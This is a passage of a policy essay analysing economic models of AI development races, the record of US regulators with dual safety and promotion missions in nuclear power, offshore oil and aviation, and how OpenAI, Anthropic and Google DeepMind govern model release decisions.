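Whether companies speed up or slow down in response depends on how well safety research works. At three quarters of the productivity that Gan assumes, the companies put 95 percent of their compute into research and the risk is 89 percent. At the assumed productivity, they put in only 50 percent. When safety research achieves little, waiting for it provides little protection, so companies hurry. As it improves, waiting becomes worthwhile, but once it is so productive that little danger remains, companies again have little reason to wait. A regulator that improved safety research from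 a poor starting point could therefore slow the race unintentionally.

### What this implies for the White House accord

The White House accord lets each company choose its own research share, so in Gan's model each still stops at the same point, where a month's delay would avoid 8.3 percent of hazard. Making the accord law would make the audits compulsory but would not change what a company gains by arriving early.

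If the audits pushed every company's safety share up to 25 percent, the risk would be 53.6 percent, as shown in the table. If the audits instead made safety research a quarter more productive, the risk would fall to 66 percent, compared with 63 percent had the companies not sped up. Gan does not model the audits themselves, so these figures depend on the assumption that the audits work.

A voluntary promise to slow down would not do much better in this model. If one company cut its research to the common pace of 0.06 percent, its two rivals would slow only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk would fall to 57 percent, and that drop is about 27 percent of what a rule binding all three would achieve. If all three made the promise, each would gain by breaking it.

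Gan finds a way to slow the race without a regulator setting the pace. If every company immediately published all its capability findings, none could get ahead, and each company's research would advance all three. Each would then bear the whole danger that its research added, so the companies would choose the common pace themselves. But even a few months' delay in publishing would bring back part of the race, and foreign rivals could read the findings too.

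### Why a single developer gives a different answer

Gan's allocation paper seems to support leaving the pace of development free. It considers one developer over the same 18 months, with a regulator deciding how the compute is split. Customers may lose up to 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received in that time, or about two months of average service.

If the regulator moves a constant amount of compute from customers to safety, this budget raises the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent and cuts the risk from 75 to 57.7 percent. Spending the safety compute early works better because the knowledge gained protects against all later danger, and customers lose less when there are fewer chips to take from them. The best rule Gan tested starts with more than a third of all compute in safety and returns to 5 percent by the middle of the capability scale. It cuts the risk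 to 51 percent without delaying development. Letting the regulator slow capability research as well lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point.

The developer in this model has no rivals and no aims of its own. It puts half its compute into research because the regulator requires it to, and the rules Gan tests never let it put in more, so the model excludes the offsetting response. The 51 percent is therefore what a safety rule could achieve if someone were already limiting the pace of development, and it can't show that a safety regulator could succeed without that limit.

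The limits on delay also differ, at 51 months for the common pace in the racing model and 12 months for the single developer. That explains some of the gap between 6 and 51 percent, but not why slowing research adds so little, because the best rules at this budget delay development by only about half a month, well below the 12-month limit.

They are held back by the limit on what customers may lose. Slower research hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and perhaps for the chips that finished research would free. In the racing model, nobody counts this loss when choosing the common pace. In the allocation model, slowing research also becomes the better choice if the limit is six times as large. Taking compute only from customers then leaves a 30 percent risk. Slowing research as well lowers the risk to 21 percent if customers can use all the freed chips, and to 14.5 percent if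 they can use none of them.

The answer also changes if research initially takes more than half of the developer's compute. Cutting a large research share loses less time per point. If research starts at 65 percent and customers can't use the freed chips, slowing research improves the best result by 8.5 points instead of 0.9. Gan cites Anthropic's registration statement for investors, according to which at most 27 percent of its compute spending went to paying customers in the first half of 2026. The remaining 73 percent or more includes free users and internal use as well as research, so the research share could be above or below 65 percent.

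### Companies that can respond to each other

The developers in Gan's race choose once and never react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can change speed at any moment, and each sees how far the other has got. A safety threshold rises steadily at a fraction $g$ of a firm's maximum development speed. Both firms face a risk of disaster only while the leader is above the threshold, and that risk may grow as the leader gets further above it.

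A simple case shows how this affects their choices. Suppose that profits grow at a rate $d$ when both firms race, that the risk above the threshold is a constant $\lambda$ a year, and that the firms discount the future at rate $r$. Starting level with each other and with the threshold, and counting the current profit rate as 1, each firm is worth

$$\frac{1}{r-gd} \ \text{ if both keep to the threshold,} \qquad \frac{1}{r-d+\lambda} \ \text{ if both race.}$$

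The firms do better by keeping to the threshold when the annual risk $\lambda$ is greater than $(1-g)d$. With $d$ at 10 percent a year and $g$ at 0.6, this means a risk above 4 percent a year.

Whether they do so also depends on whether either could gain by breaking away. When the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome. At intermediate levels, either racing or pacing can be stable, depending on what each expects of the other. When the danger is high, only pacing is stable. No government has to set the speed for these outcomes to occur.

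A safety rule can therefore increase risk if the pace of development is left free. A rule that speeds up safety research raises $g$, so the firms give up less by waiting, and pacing becomes easier to sustain. But a rule that improves containment lowers $\lambda$, which makes pacing harder to sustain. In the example, if $\lambda$ fell from 5 to 3 percent a year, the firms would prefer to race. If they had been keeping to the threshold, the rule would have raised the risk from zero to 3 percent a year.

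So it may matter which safety rule the regulator chooses. But research and containment are hard to separate in practice, and firms in this model cannot invest in safety because the threshold rises by itself. Faster safety research can't guarantee restraint either, because racing remains stable at some levels of danger even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its internal models for a while can build a lead before its rival can respond. An audit that revealed what companies were developing could therefore slow the race, even without a limit on the pace of development. Gan's model leaves out this effect because its companies never respond to new information. The effect may be small under the White House accord, which does not require companies to publish their audit results.

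### When fewer chips make things worse

A capability control used alone, such as a limit on chips, can also reduce safety, even if a regulator adopts it to prevent the faster racing that safety rules can cause.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending toward speed and makes disaster more likely if one of them succeeds. Giving each firm more resources always brings success sooner, but its effect on that risk depends on the number of firms. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each then has enough for both speed and safety.

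The effect reverses beyond a critical market size, where extra chips make disaster more likely. Firms still race at that point, even though the danger of success outweighs its benefits on average. A firm that left would suffer just as much from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. A regulator with power only over chips would need to know whether the industry had passed that size. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

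Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about restraint by one company, because they expect rivals to slow down if that company can convincingly commit to slowing down. In Gan's model, rivals' reaction to a small cut depends on the ratio of the prize's value to the value of each company's ordinary business. With $N$ companies, rivals slow down if this ratio is above $N(N-2)$ and speed up if it is below. For three companies the threshold is 3, the same ratio Gan assumes, so if the prize were slightly smaller, rivals would respond to a small cut by speeding up.

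A tax on compute raises a similar difficulty. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, assume that a developer's odds of avoiding disaster rise with the compute it spends on safety and change with the performance of its system:

$$s = \frac{A\,X_s^{\alpha}}{p^{\theta}}, \qquad p = B\,X_p^{\beta}.$$

Here $s$ is the odds of avoiding disaster, $p$ is performance, $X_s$ and $X_p$ are the compute spent on each, and $A$ and $B$ are constants. A higher $\theta$ means that more capable systems are harder to make safe. Jensen and colleagues solved numerically for how competing developers behave and found that more expensive compute improves safety only if $\theta$ is greater than $\alpha/\beta$.

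Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both one half, and a developer quadruples the compute it uses for both performance and safety. Performance doubles. If $\theta$ is 1.5, the odds of avoiding disaster fall by 29 percent, so a tax that reduces both uses of compute makes the developer safer. If $\theta$ is 0.5, the odds rise by 41 percent, and the same tax makes the developer less safe. Nobody has measured $\theta$ for frontier AI, and laboratory safety benchmarks give only a rough idea of how safety improves with compute.

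Jensen and colleagues also examined the effect of subsidising a single developer. A large enough subsidy makes disaster very unlikely, because a developer that is sure to win can spend its cheap compute on safety. A small subsidy can make disaster more likely by intensifying the race.

### A weak rule on the wrong company

Developers sometimes respond to a safety rule by doing less safety work, even without a race. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, consider a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a use such as medical screening. The two share the revenue, and customers pay more for a safer product.

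An invented example shows how a rule can backfire in the simplest version of the model. Each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, which the two companies split evenly. Each company pays the square of the amount of safety it adds. With no regulation, each adds 0.5, so the product has a safety level of 1 and each company makes a profit of 0.75.

Now suppose a regulator makes the specialist responsible for reaching a safety level of 0.9. The developer can stop working on safety because the law will make the specialist do all of it. The final safety level drops to 0.9. The developer's earnings rise to 0.9, while the specialist, which now pays for all the safety work, is left with 0.09.

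A pair of safety rules can leave everyone better off than no regulation would. Suppose the developer must reach a safety level of 0.6 before handing the model over, and the specialist must then raise it to 1.2. Each company adds 0.6 and earns 0.84. Without the rules, each does too little because the other takes half of the revenue from its effort. With them, each can count on the other to do its part.

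In the full model, where the companies also bargain over how to split the revenue, Laufer and colleagues find that weak rules on specialists alone still backfire under a wide range of conditions. In one simulation with three specialists, such a rule lowered safety in two of the three fields. These results count against From the New World's proposal to apply every rule at the fine-tuning stage, at least if the rules there are weak. They don't show that anyone must control the pace of development, because a second safety rule fixes the problem in this model.

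### What to measure

These models give different results mostly because they rest on different assumptions about how developers behave, and almost nobody has tested those assumptions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Gan's two papers, and the paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are working papers that have not been peer reviewed.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who raced in pairs. In each round, a participant could advance one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they raised the chance of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

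The offsetting response occurs only if people take more risks when doing so becomes less dangerous, but Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference between the groups with maximums of 60 and 90 percent. Participants seemed to react more to each other. They were more likely to move unsafely after their opponent had done so, and falling behind also tended to encourage unsafe moves. If developers behave the same way, safety rules would speed up development less than Gan predicts, but rivalry would still keep it fast. This evidence is weak because the findings about opponents came from exploratory analysis after the main hypotheses had failed, and the participants were not running AI companies.

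The most useful measurement would be the share of compute that each developer puts into capability research before and after a safety requirement takes effect. Gan's model predicts that raising the safety share from 5 to 10 percent would increase the research share from 50 to 59 percent. If the research share stayed at 50 percent, developers would not be offsetting the rule, and if it fell, the rule would be slowing them down as well as making them safer.

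A before-and-after comparison would not be enough, because these shares already vary a lot. According to figures Gan cites, research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. That fall is as large as the rise Gan predicts from a 25 percent safety share. A regulator would learn more by introducing the requirement at different times for different developers and comparing them, though this would be unfair to those who went first.

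The accounts should also record where the safety compute came from. If it was taken from capability research, the safety rule would itself have slowed development, and a separate limit on speed would be less urgent. Companies' financial statements can't show this because they report dollars, not compute, and often group research with free services and internal use.

The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 offer another test. Auditors could check whether rivals moved compute into or out of capability research during those weeks. Release dates are a poor substitute for compute data, since companies may have planned a release months before a rival paused.

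It would also help to know how much a lead helps a company. Gan assumes that a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5, and halving the effect of a lead lowers the racing risk from 75 to 49 percent. Sales records could show how many customers a company keeps once its rivals release a comparable model. If most of them leave, a lead matters less than Gan assumes, and a safety regulator could leave the pace of development free with less risk.

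## Does an agency with two missions neglect one of them?

Supporters of separate bodies fear that a regulator responsible for both growth and safety will neglect safety. The United States tried to prevent this by separating the two missions in nuclear power in 1974, in aviation in 1996, and in offshore oil in 2010 and 2011. It has since partly reversed the separation in nuclear power and mostly reversed it in offshore oil.

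### Nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors and made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging the new industry and keeping it safe. By the early 1970s, critics accused the commission of setting weak standards for radiation, plant sites and emergency cooling. At hearings on emergency cooling that began in 1972, some of the government's reactor experts doubted that the standards were adequate. Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, while research and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

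After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, President Carter asked a commission under John Kemeny to investigate. The *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not given primary consideration to overall safety. One of the NRC's own commissioners still thought the agency was "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". An overview chapter, *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, added that the agency had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

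When a safety problem affected many plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission labelled it "generic", and could then license each plant without solving it. Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake of cutting back the emergency cooling water. Nobody passed a clear warning to the Three Mile Island operators.

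Four years after the split, the NRC still had many of the old commission's habits, probably in part because much of its staff had come from there. But even an agency with one legal mission can have two tasks. The NRC had to issue licences, which everyone could count, and also look for dangers missed in licensing.

Later critics made the opposite complaint, that the NRC was too cautious. In Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), President Trump contrasted the 133 completed reactors that the government authorised between 1954 and 1978 with the two authorised since then that had entered commercial operation. He blamed the agency for guarding against remote risks without regard to the downsides of such caution. The numbers are weak evidence for this, because the NRC had few new plants to approve. Utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors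 before Three Mile Island, as construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected.

Congress had already changed the agency's mission in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which requires the NRC to regulate efficiently and not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear power's new rule book* (2026), the NRC first responded that "efficiency" meant the same in the act as in the principles the agency had adopted in 1991. In January 2025 it approved a new mission statement, under which it protects the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. Trump's order goes further and makes "facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety" part of the mission.

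The act and the order require different things. A regulator can comply with the act by dropping rules that prevent no harm. That is roughly the mandate that worked best in the earlier example of a safety body that could refuse a model. The order's duty to facilitate nuclear power is closer to the Atomic Energy Commission's mandate.

The deadlines in the order may matter more than the wording of the mission. The NRC must decide on a new reactor within 18 months and on the continued operation of an existing one within a year. It charges applicants by the hour, and the order enforces the deadlines by capping those fees, so a reviewer who finds a difficult problem in the seventeenth month may cost the agency money. The NRC's *Mission Alignment* (2025), a report to Congress, calls safety and security the agency's "North Star", but also describes plans for new performance indicators that will track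 timeliness, which will not show whether a reviewer missed a flaw.

The NRC carried out more of the order in late 2026. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes a November rule that sets strict deadlines for hearings on contested licences. The same month, the agency moved to narrow the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel dating from the 1950s that Kemeny's commission had wanted to strengthen. The panel would concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" issues and stop its regular reviews of the agency's safety research, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

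Another rule brings the NRC closer to the Department of Energy, which took over the other half of the old Atomic Energy Commission's work. Companies can now support a licence application with evidence from demonstration reactors authorised by the department or the military. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that the NRC insists its reviews remain independent and its safety standards have not changed. But reviewers need time and experience to challenge another department's evidence, and one of the NRC's commissioners told Congress in May that the agency had been losing its most senior people.

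It is too early to tell whether any of this makes reactors more dangerous, because serious accidents are rare and companies have barely begun to build under the new rules. The 1979 evidence is more useful for the question of structure, because it shows that an agency can keep regulating as if it had a duty to promote an industry after it has lost that duty.

### Offshore oil

The Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service in 1982. The agency leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's income from the leases and regulated the safety of the companies' rigs. A 2008 report by the department's inspector general found that employees had accepted gifts from energy companies, steered contracts to favoured firms, and taken drugs and had sex with industry staff (AP, *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies separated after 2010 Gulf oil*, 2026). In April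 2010 an explosion destroyed BP's Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 people. Nearly 5 million barrels of oil spilled over three months.

The Obama administration divided the agency into three:

- The Office of Natural Resources Revenue collects royalties and other payments.
- The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management handled leasing, estimates of resources and environmental review.
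- The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement inspected rigs and enforced the rules.

In 2011 a bipartisan commission concluded that putting leasing and safety in the same office had caused "internal tensions and a confusion of goals", according to an article on Jared Huffman's House website, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026). The commission thought this had also made the agency easier for outsiders to pressure.

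Separating safety from leasing did not solve every problem. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the safety bureau was still investigating accidents under policies from before the spill. In 2019 the bureau loosened some of the blowout-prevention rules it had adopted in 2016. The bureau's independence was limited because it and the leasing bureau reported to the same assistant secretary, who worked for a president who wanted more drilling.

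On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, that reunited the leasing and safety bureaus and left revenue collection separate. Its stated reasons are that the two bureaus, which already shared offices, had duplicate managers and computer systems, and that a single agency can deal with safety "more holistically", from leasing to the removal of old rigs. The second reason is essentially the case for joint control, since an office that decides where companies may drill can make good use of what inspectors know.

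The order also dismisses the idea that leasing and safety conflict, because it holds that the disaster was mainly the fault of companies and not of how the old agency was organised. This argument is weak because a safety regulator exists to catch companies' mistakes, so it may also have failed even if the companies were mainly at fault.

The department accepts that collecting revenue may conflict with safety. But the revenue comes from leases, so pressure to raise money would mostly affect an agency's leasing decisions. Moving payment collection to another office does not remove that pressure.

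Opinions on the merger differ. The offshore industry's trade association told AP that having two overlapping agencies had caused inconsistencies and delays. The lead investigator of the 2011 commission called the merger "exceedingly reckless", but Walter Cruickshank, a longtime offshore regulator, thought safety could remain a focus if the government designed the new agency properly.

The effect of the merger will be hard to measure because staffing and duties are changing too. Saving Seafood (2026) reported that the two bureaus' staff had fallen from 1,500 under President Biden to about 1,000, while the new agency must also oversee a new seabed mining industry. The administration has proposed cutting another 20 percent of the staff, although Burgum says he wants more inspectors. If accidents increase, critics could blame the merger when the real cause was a staff shortage.

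An early decision by the new agency is equally hard to interpret. In August it proposed relaxing safety rules for Arctic drilling, including those on relief rigs and blowout preventer monitoring, according to gCaptain's *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*. But the proposal carries out a presidential order, and the separate safety bureau would probably have received the same instructions.

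### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 made what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responsible for both promoting civil aviation and keeping it safe. In May 1996, a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Investigators blamed the airline, a maintenance contractor and the FAA, which had not required smoke detectors or fire suppression in that type of cargo hold. That October, Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote air commerce.

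This reform was much weaker than the one in nuclear power. The legislators who negotiated the final text explained that they wanted to address a public perception that the FAA's two missions might conflict, and did not intend to change how the agency was organised or what it did. Nobody moved to another agency, and the FAA went on certifying aircraft in much the same way.

The FAA relies heavily on the manufacturer when it certifies an airliner. The manufacturer proposes a plan for showing that each part meets the rules. The FAA reviews some of the evidence itself and delegates the rest to a unit inside the company. The company pays the unit's members, who check tests and calculations on the FAA's behalf. The FAA supervises the unit and issues the final certificate. It used to choose the engineers who did this work, and they reported to FAA staff. Under a system the FAA introduced in 2005,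 the company chooses and manages them. The FAA delegates mainly because most of the experts work for industry, which also makes AI evaluation difficult.

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made the software more powerful during development and did not mention the software in the pilots' manual. Two of the aircraft crashed after faulty readings triggered the software, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

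In October 2019 a panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions found that the FAA could not judge the software properly because information about it was too scattered. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA. In its final report of September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed Boeing for faulty assumptions, commercial pressure and concealment, and the FAA for poor oversight. The committee cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the respondents who did delegated work had perceived potential undue pressure. It also found cases where FAA managers had overruled their own specialists at Boeing's request.

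In January 2020, however, a committee appointed by the Transportation Department judged the delegation system effective overall and wanted to improve it rather than replace it. The wider safety record gives this view some support. Delegation was in use throughout the period between February 2009 and January 2025, when no crash of an American airliner killed more than one person.

Congress had passed a law expanding delegation weeks before the first crash. In December 2020 it reversed course, requiring the FAA to approve the individual engineers who act on the agency's behalf at large manufacturers and forbidding companies to interfere with them.

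The 1996 reform removed the FAA's statutory duty to promote aviation but left nearly everything else as it was. When the 737 MAX was certified, many of the people who checked Boeing's work had a Boeing manager who needed the aircraft finished. The MAX is often taken as proof that removing a dual mandate does not work, but it is better evidence that a conflict of interest can survive among the people who do the checking after it has been removed from the statute.

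### What studies of many agencies find

All three histories include a disaster, so they are a poor guide to how often mixed missions cause one. They also tend to make whatever reform comes next look effective. Suppose an industry has a 2 percent chance of a disaster every year, however the government organises its regulator. After a disaster and a reorganisation, there is an 82 percent chance that the next ten years will pass without another disaster, and people will credit the reorganisation.

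In *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan (2017) looked at a much broader set of agencies. Commentators had blamed mixed missions for the 2008 financial crisis, the Gulf spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident, and Carrigan asked whether regulators with mixed missions do perform worse. He used the White House budget office's scores for federal programmes under President George W. Bush. The office rated each programme from 0 to 100 on its purpose, planning, management and results, with results counting for half.

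Regulators that also had other functions scored lower on average than agencies that only regulated, and lower than agencies that did not regulate at all. This gives some support, beyond famous disasters, to the common belief that an agency with two missions neglects one of them. But the scores measure how well budget officials thought a programme met its targets, not how many accidents it prevented. Legislators may also give mixed missions to agencies with harder jobs, which might have scored poorly with a single mission too.

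Carrigan is more sceptical about the offshore case, and doubts that collecting revenue corrupted the oversight of rigs. The employees at the centre of the 2008 scandal worked in the revenue branch near Denver, far from the inspectors in the Gulf region, who had different managers. The enthusiasm for drilling came largely from elected politicians of both parties, who wanted domestic oil and the income from it. On this reading, splitting the agency would not have helped much, because both halves would have worked for the same politicians.

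The internal separation did not prevent all misconduct. In 2010 the inspector general reported that inspectors in the agency's office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had also accepted gifts from companies they inspected, and that one had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating a job with it. This looks like ordinary regulatory capture, which can also occur in an agency with a single mission. It supports Carrigan's doubts about the effect of collecting revenue, but not the idea that the inspectors were doing their job well.

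Combining functions can also have benefits that a count of failures leaves out. Carrigan describes the debate over whether the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, should supervise large banks as well as set interest rates. Supporters pointed out that supervising banks gave it data for monetary policy and helped it decide when to lend in an emergency. Opponents pointed to the large banks that had failed under its supervision.

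His later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), finds that agencies with more programmes performed worse, and suggests that this was largely because they were more likely to have to take conflicting stances toward the same people. The old offshore agency, for example, had to treat an oil company as both a customer for leases and a possible offender. If this is the main cause, an agency could have several functions without much trouble as long as they don't require conflicting stances toward the same people.

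Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, offers a different explanation, building on the theory of how effort is divided among several tasks. He argues that agencies systematically underperform on goals that are hard to measure and conflict with more measurable ones. The US Forest Service, for instance, can measure its timber sales much more easily than the condition of wildlife habitat. Splitting the agency may not be practical when both goals concern the same forest. Biber therefore considers giving a second agency a say in the first one's decisions, as with the wildlife consultations and permit vetoes described earlier.

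His account fits the American cases fairly well, including those where the agency had only one legal mission. The NRC in 1979 could count licences, and the FAA could see whether it was holding up Boeing's schedule, but neither could easily measure the danger it had overlooked. Removing promotion from an agency's legal mission doesn't make that danger easier to measure.

### Two kinds of conflict

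Promotion conflicts with safety because it aims to expand an activity, while safety regulation aims to reduce the danger from it. A capability cap and a safety requirement for AI both reduce danger, so an agency in charge of both would have two tools for what is, at least in principle, one goal. The record of agencies that both promote and regulate an activity is therefore not direct evidence that an agency with both AI controls would fail.

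How much of this evidence applies to AI depends on why agencies with two missions perform poorly. Carrigan's article suggests that the cause is taking conflicting stances toward the same companies. If so, a joint AI agency should avoid most of the problem, because it would be restraining developers both when it capped their training compute and when it inspected their safeguards.

Biber's explanation is less reassuring, because auditors can count chips but can't easily tell whether a safeguard would stop a determined attacker or a misaligned model. An agency with both controls might concentrate on enforcing the cap and neglect the quality of safeguards. The two tasks would compete for its staff, but they would not conflict as leasing and safety did. The neglect should also do less damage, because enforcing the cap would still reduce some of the danger.

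But whoever sets a cap has to give some weight to the benefits of AI, which brings back part of the conflict between promotion and safety. Developers, their customers and ministers who worry about foreign rivals will press for a higher cap. An official who wants to agree with them will be tempted to conclude that the safeguards are good enough to allow it. This temptation grows stronger the more the cap depends on the safeguards.

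Offshore leasing controls the scale of a dangerous activity. The leasing office decides how much of the seabed companies may drill, much as an AI regulator might decide how much compute AI companies may use. In the old agency, the people who made that decision were expected to increase production and income. The 2011 commission's findings therefore concern an agency that controlled both scale and safety while also promoting the industry. We can't infer from them what would have happened if the leasing office had had no interest in more drilling.

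The FAA's handling of Boeing after the MAX crashes is a more encouraging example. In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight, and inspectors found serious quality-control problems at Boeing and a supplier. The FAA, which controlled both the pace of production and the safety of the aircraft for the next 21 months, refused to let Boeing build more than 38 a month until quality improved. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025 after further inspections.

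Boeing and the airlines had strong reasons to want faster production, so the FAA was under some pressure to relax the cap. Joint control ought to work as it did here, where the FAA could use the cap to make Boeing fix its factory and learned from its own inspections when the cap could safely rise. But this is only one case, under intense public attention, and the cap limited the number of aircraft rather than what an aircraft could do. FAA inspectors also understood aircraft factories far better than any government yet understands frontier AI.

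### A comparison that would help

To learn whether one body can handle both a limit on AI scale and a set of safeguards, researchers would need to compare joint and separate arrangements in which no body has a duty to promote the industry. Most studies of dual mandates are instead about agencies that both regulate and promote an industry.

| Missions | One body | Two bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Both controls mainly aim to reduce harm | A French prefect limits the quantity of dangerous chemicals at a site and sets its safety conditions | In Britain, a local planning authority limits the quantity and a national regulator polices safety |
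| One control also serves to promote the industry | The American offshore agency before 2010, and its successor since July 2026 | The leasing and safety bureaus from 2011 to 2026 |

Chemical sites offer a promising comparison between separate and joint control. A British company needs consent from its local planning authority to keep more than a certain quantity of a dangerous chemical, while the Health and Safety Executive and the environmental regulators jointly oversee how it runs the site. In France, the prefect, who represents the national government locally, covers both matters in a single permit. Until Britain left the European Union, both countries applied the same European law on major industrial accidents, which makes their records easier to compare.

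Researchers could match sites that held similar chemicals and compare how they were regulated. If French officials left more safety defects uncorrected, that would support the worry that a single body concentrates on the control it can measure. If French permits more often allowed larger stocks where the safeguards were better, that would support the claim that a single body coordinates the two controls better. A regulator can also reduce accidents by approving almost nothing, so researchers would need to record refusals and delays.

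Accident counts alone would reveal only large differences between the two countries. If each country had 1,000 comparable sites, and each site had a serious accident once every 400 years on average, 20 years of records would contain about 50 accidents per country. That would be enough to detect an accident rate 50 percent higher in one country, but not one 10 percent higher. Inspection findings and near misses would give more data if inspectors in both countries recorded them the same way.

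The comparison would be imperfect. British planners have to consult the safety regulator, so the two bodies are partly bound by shared rules, and planners also care about local jobs. Chemical stocks also grow more slowly than AI capabilities, so an arrangement that gives two bodies a year to respond to each other might work well for a chemical plant and still be too slow for a frontier AI developer.

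## Who decides inside an AI developer

On paper, every AI developer sets capability and safety controls jointly, because the same management is responsible for both speed and safety. In practice, much depends on whether the people who judge a model's safety can stop the people who build it.

### One release decision at three companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a threshold policy for cases such as when the first tests of a new model suggest that it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Each policy lists dangerous capabilities and sets out what the company will do when a model reaches one. Anthropic published the first such policy in 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

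Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI cannot release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI (2025) listed a preparedness team as responsible for measuring capabilities. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, then recommends safeguards. But The Decoder notes that management makes the final decision and appoints the group's members.

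The Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, sits above management. It can halt a release under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which is weaker than a duty to consult it.

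The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on regular Risk Reports and a published roadmap of safety work. The 2025 version gave the final decision on a model to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is a group that holds no shares in the company but selects a majority of its board. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also let the trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewer. To stop a release, though, the trust would have to work through the directors. The Responsible Scaling Officer has also had duties beyond safety. In 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer.

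At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body must approve a safety case before the company can deploy a model broadly, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system's risk is acceptable. This body appears to have a veto that OpenAI's advisory group lacks. However, frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the framework's governance section thin and finds little accountability to anyone outside the company.

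| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who measures capability | Preparedness team (as listed in 2025) | Company evaluators, with some outside review | Company evaluators |
| Who judges safeguards | Safety Advisory Group, which recommends | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 rules) | Internal governance body, which approves a safety case |
| Who decides on release | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 rules) | Management, once the governance body approves |
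| Who can stop training | Management; safety, security and research teams after an alert | Management | Management |
| Who can overrule them | Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board | Board of directors | Google's management and Alphabet's board, as owners |

The entries for Google DeepMind's management and owners are based more on ordinary company law than on its framework. None of the three companies clearly gives the final decision to people whose only job is safety.

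### What a safety team can do without control of the chips

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It pledged the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team, and its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike indicated that the team had not received the promised compute because the company was focused on launching products, according to The Hindu's *ChapGPT-maker OpenAI partners with AI Safety Institute*.

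That August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20 percent of the company's compute, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. By then the compute was for safety measures in general, so no particular team could complain if it didn't get it. Outsiders would also find the pledge hard to check, since a company can count much ordinary testing as safety work.

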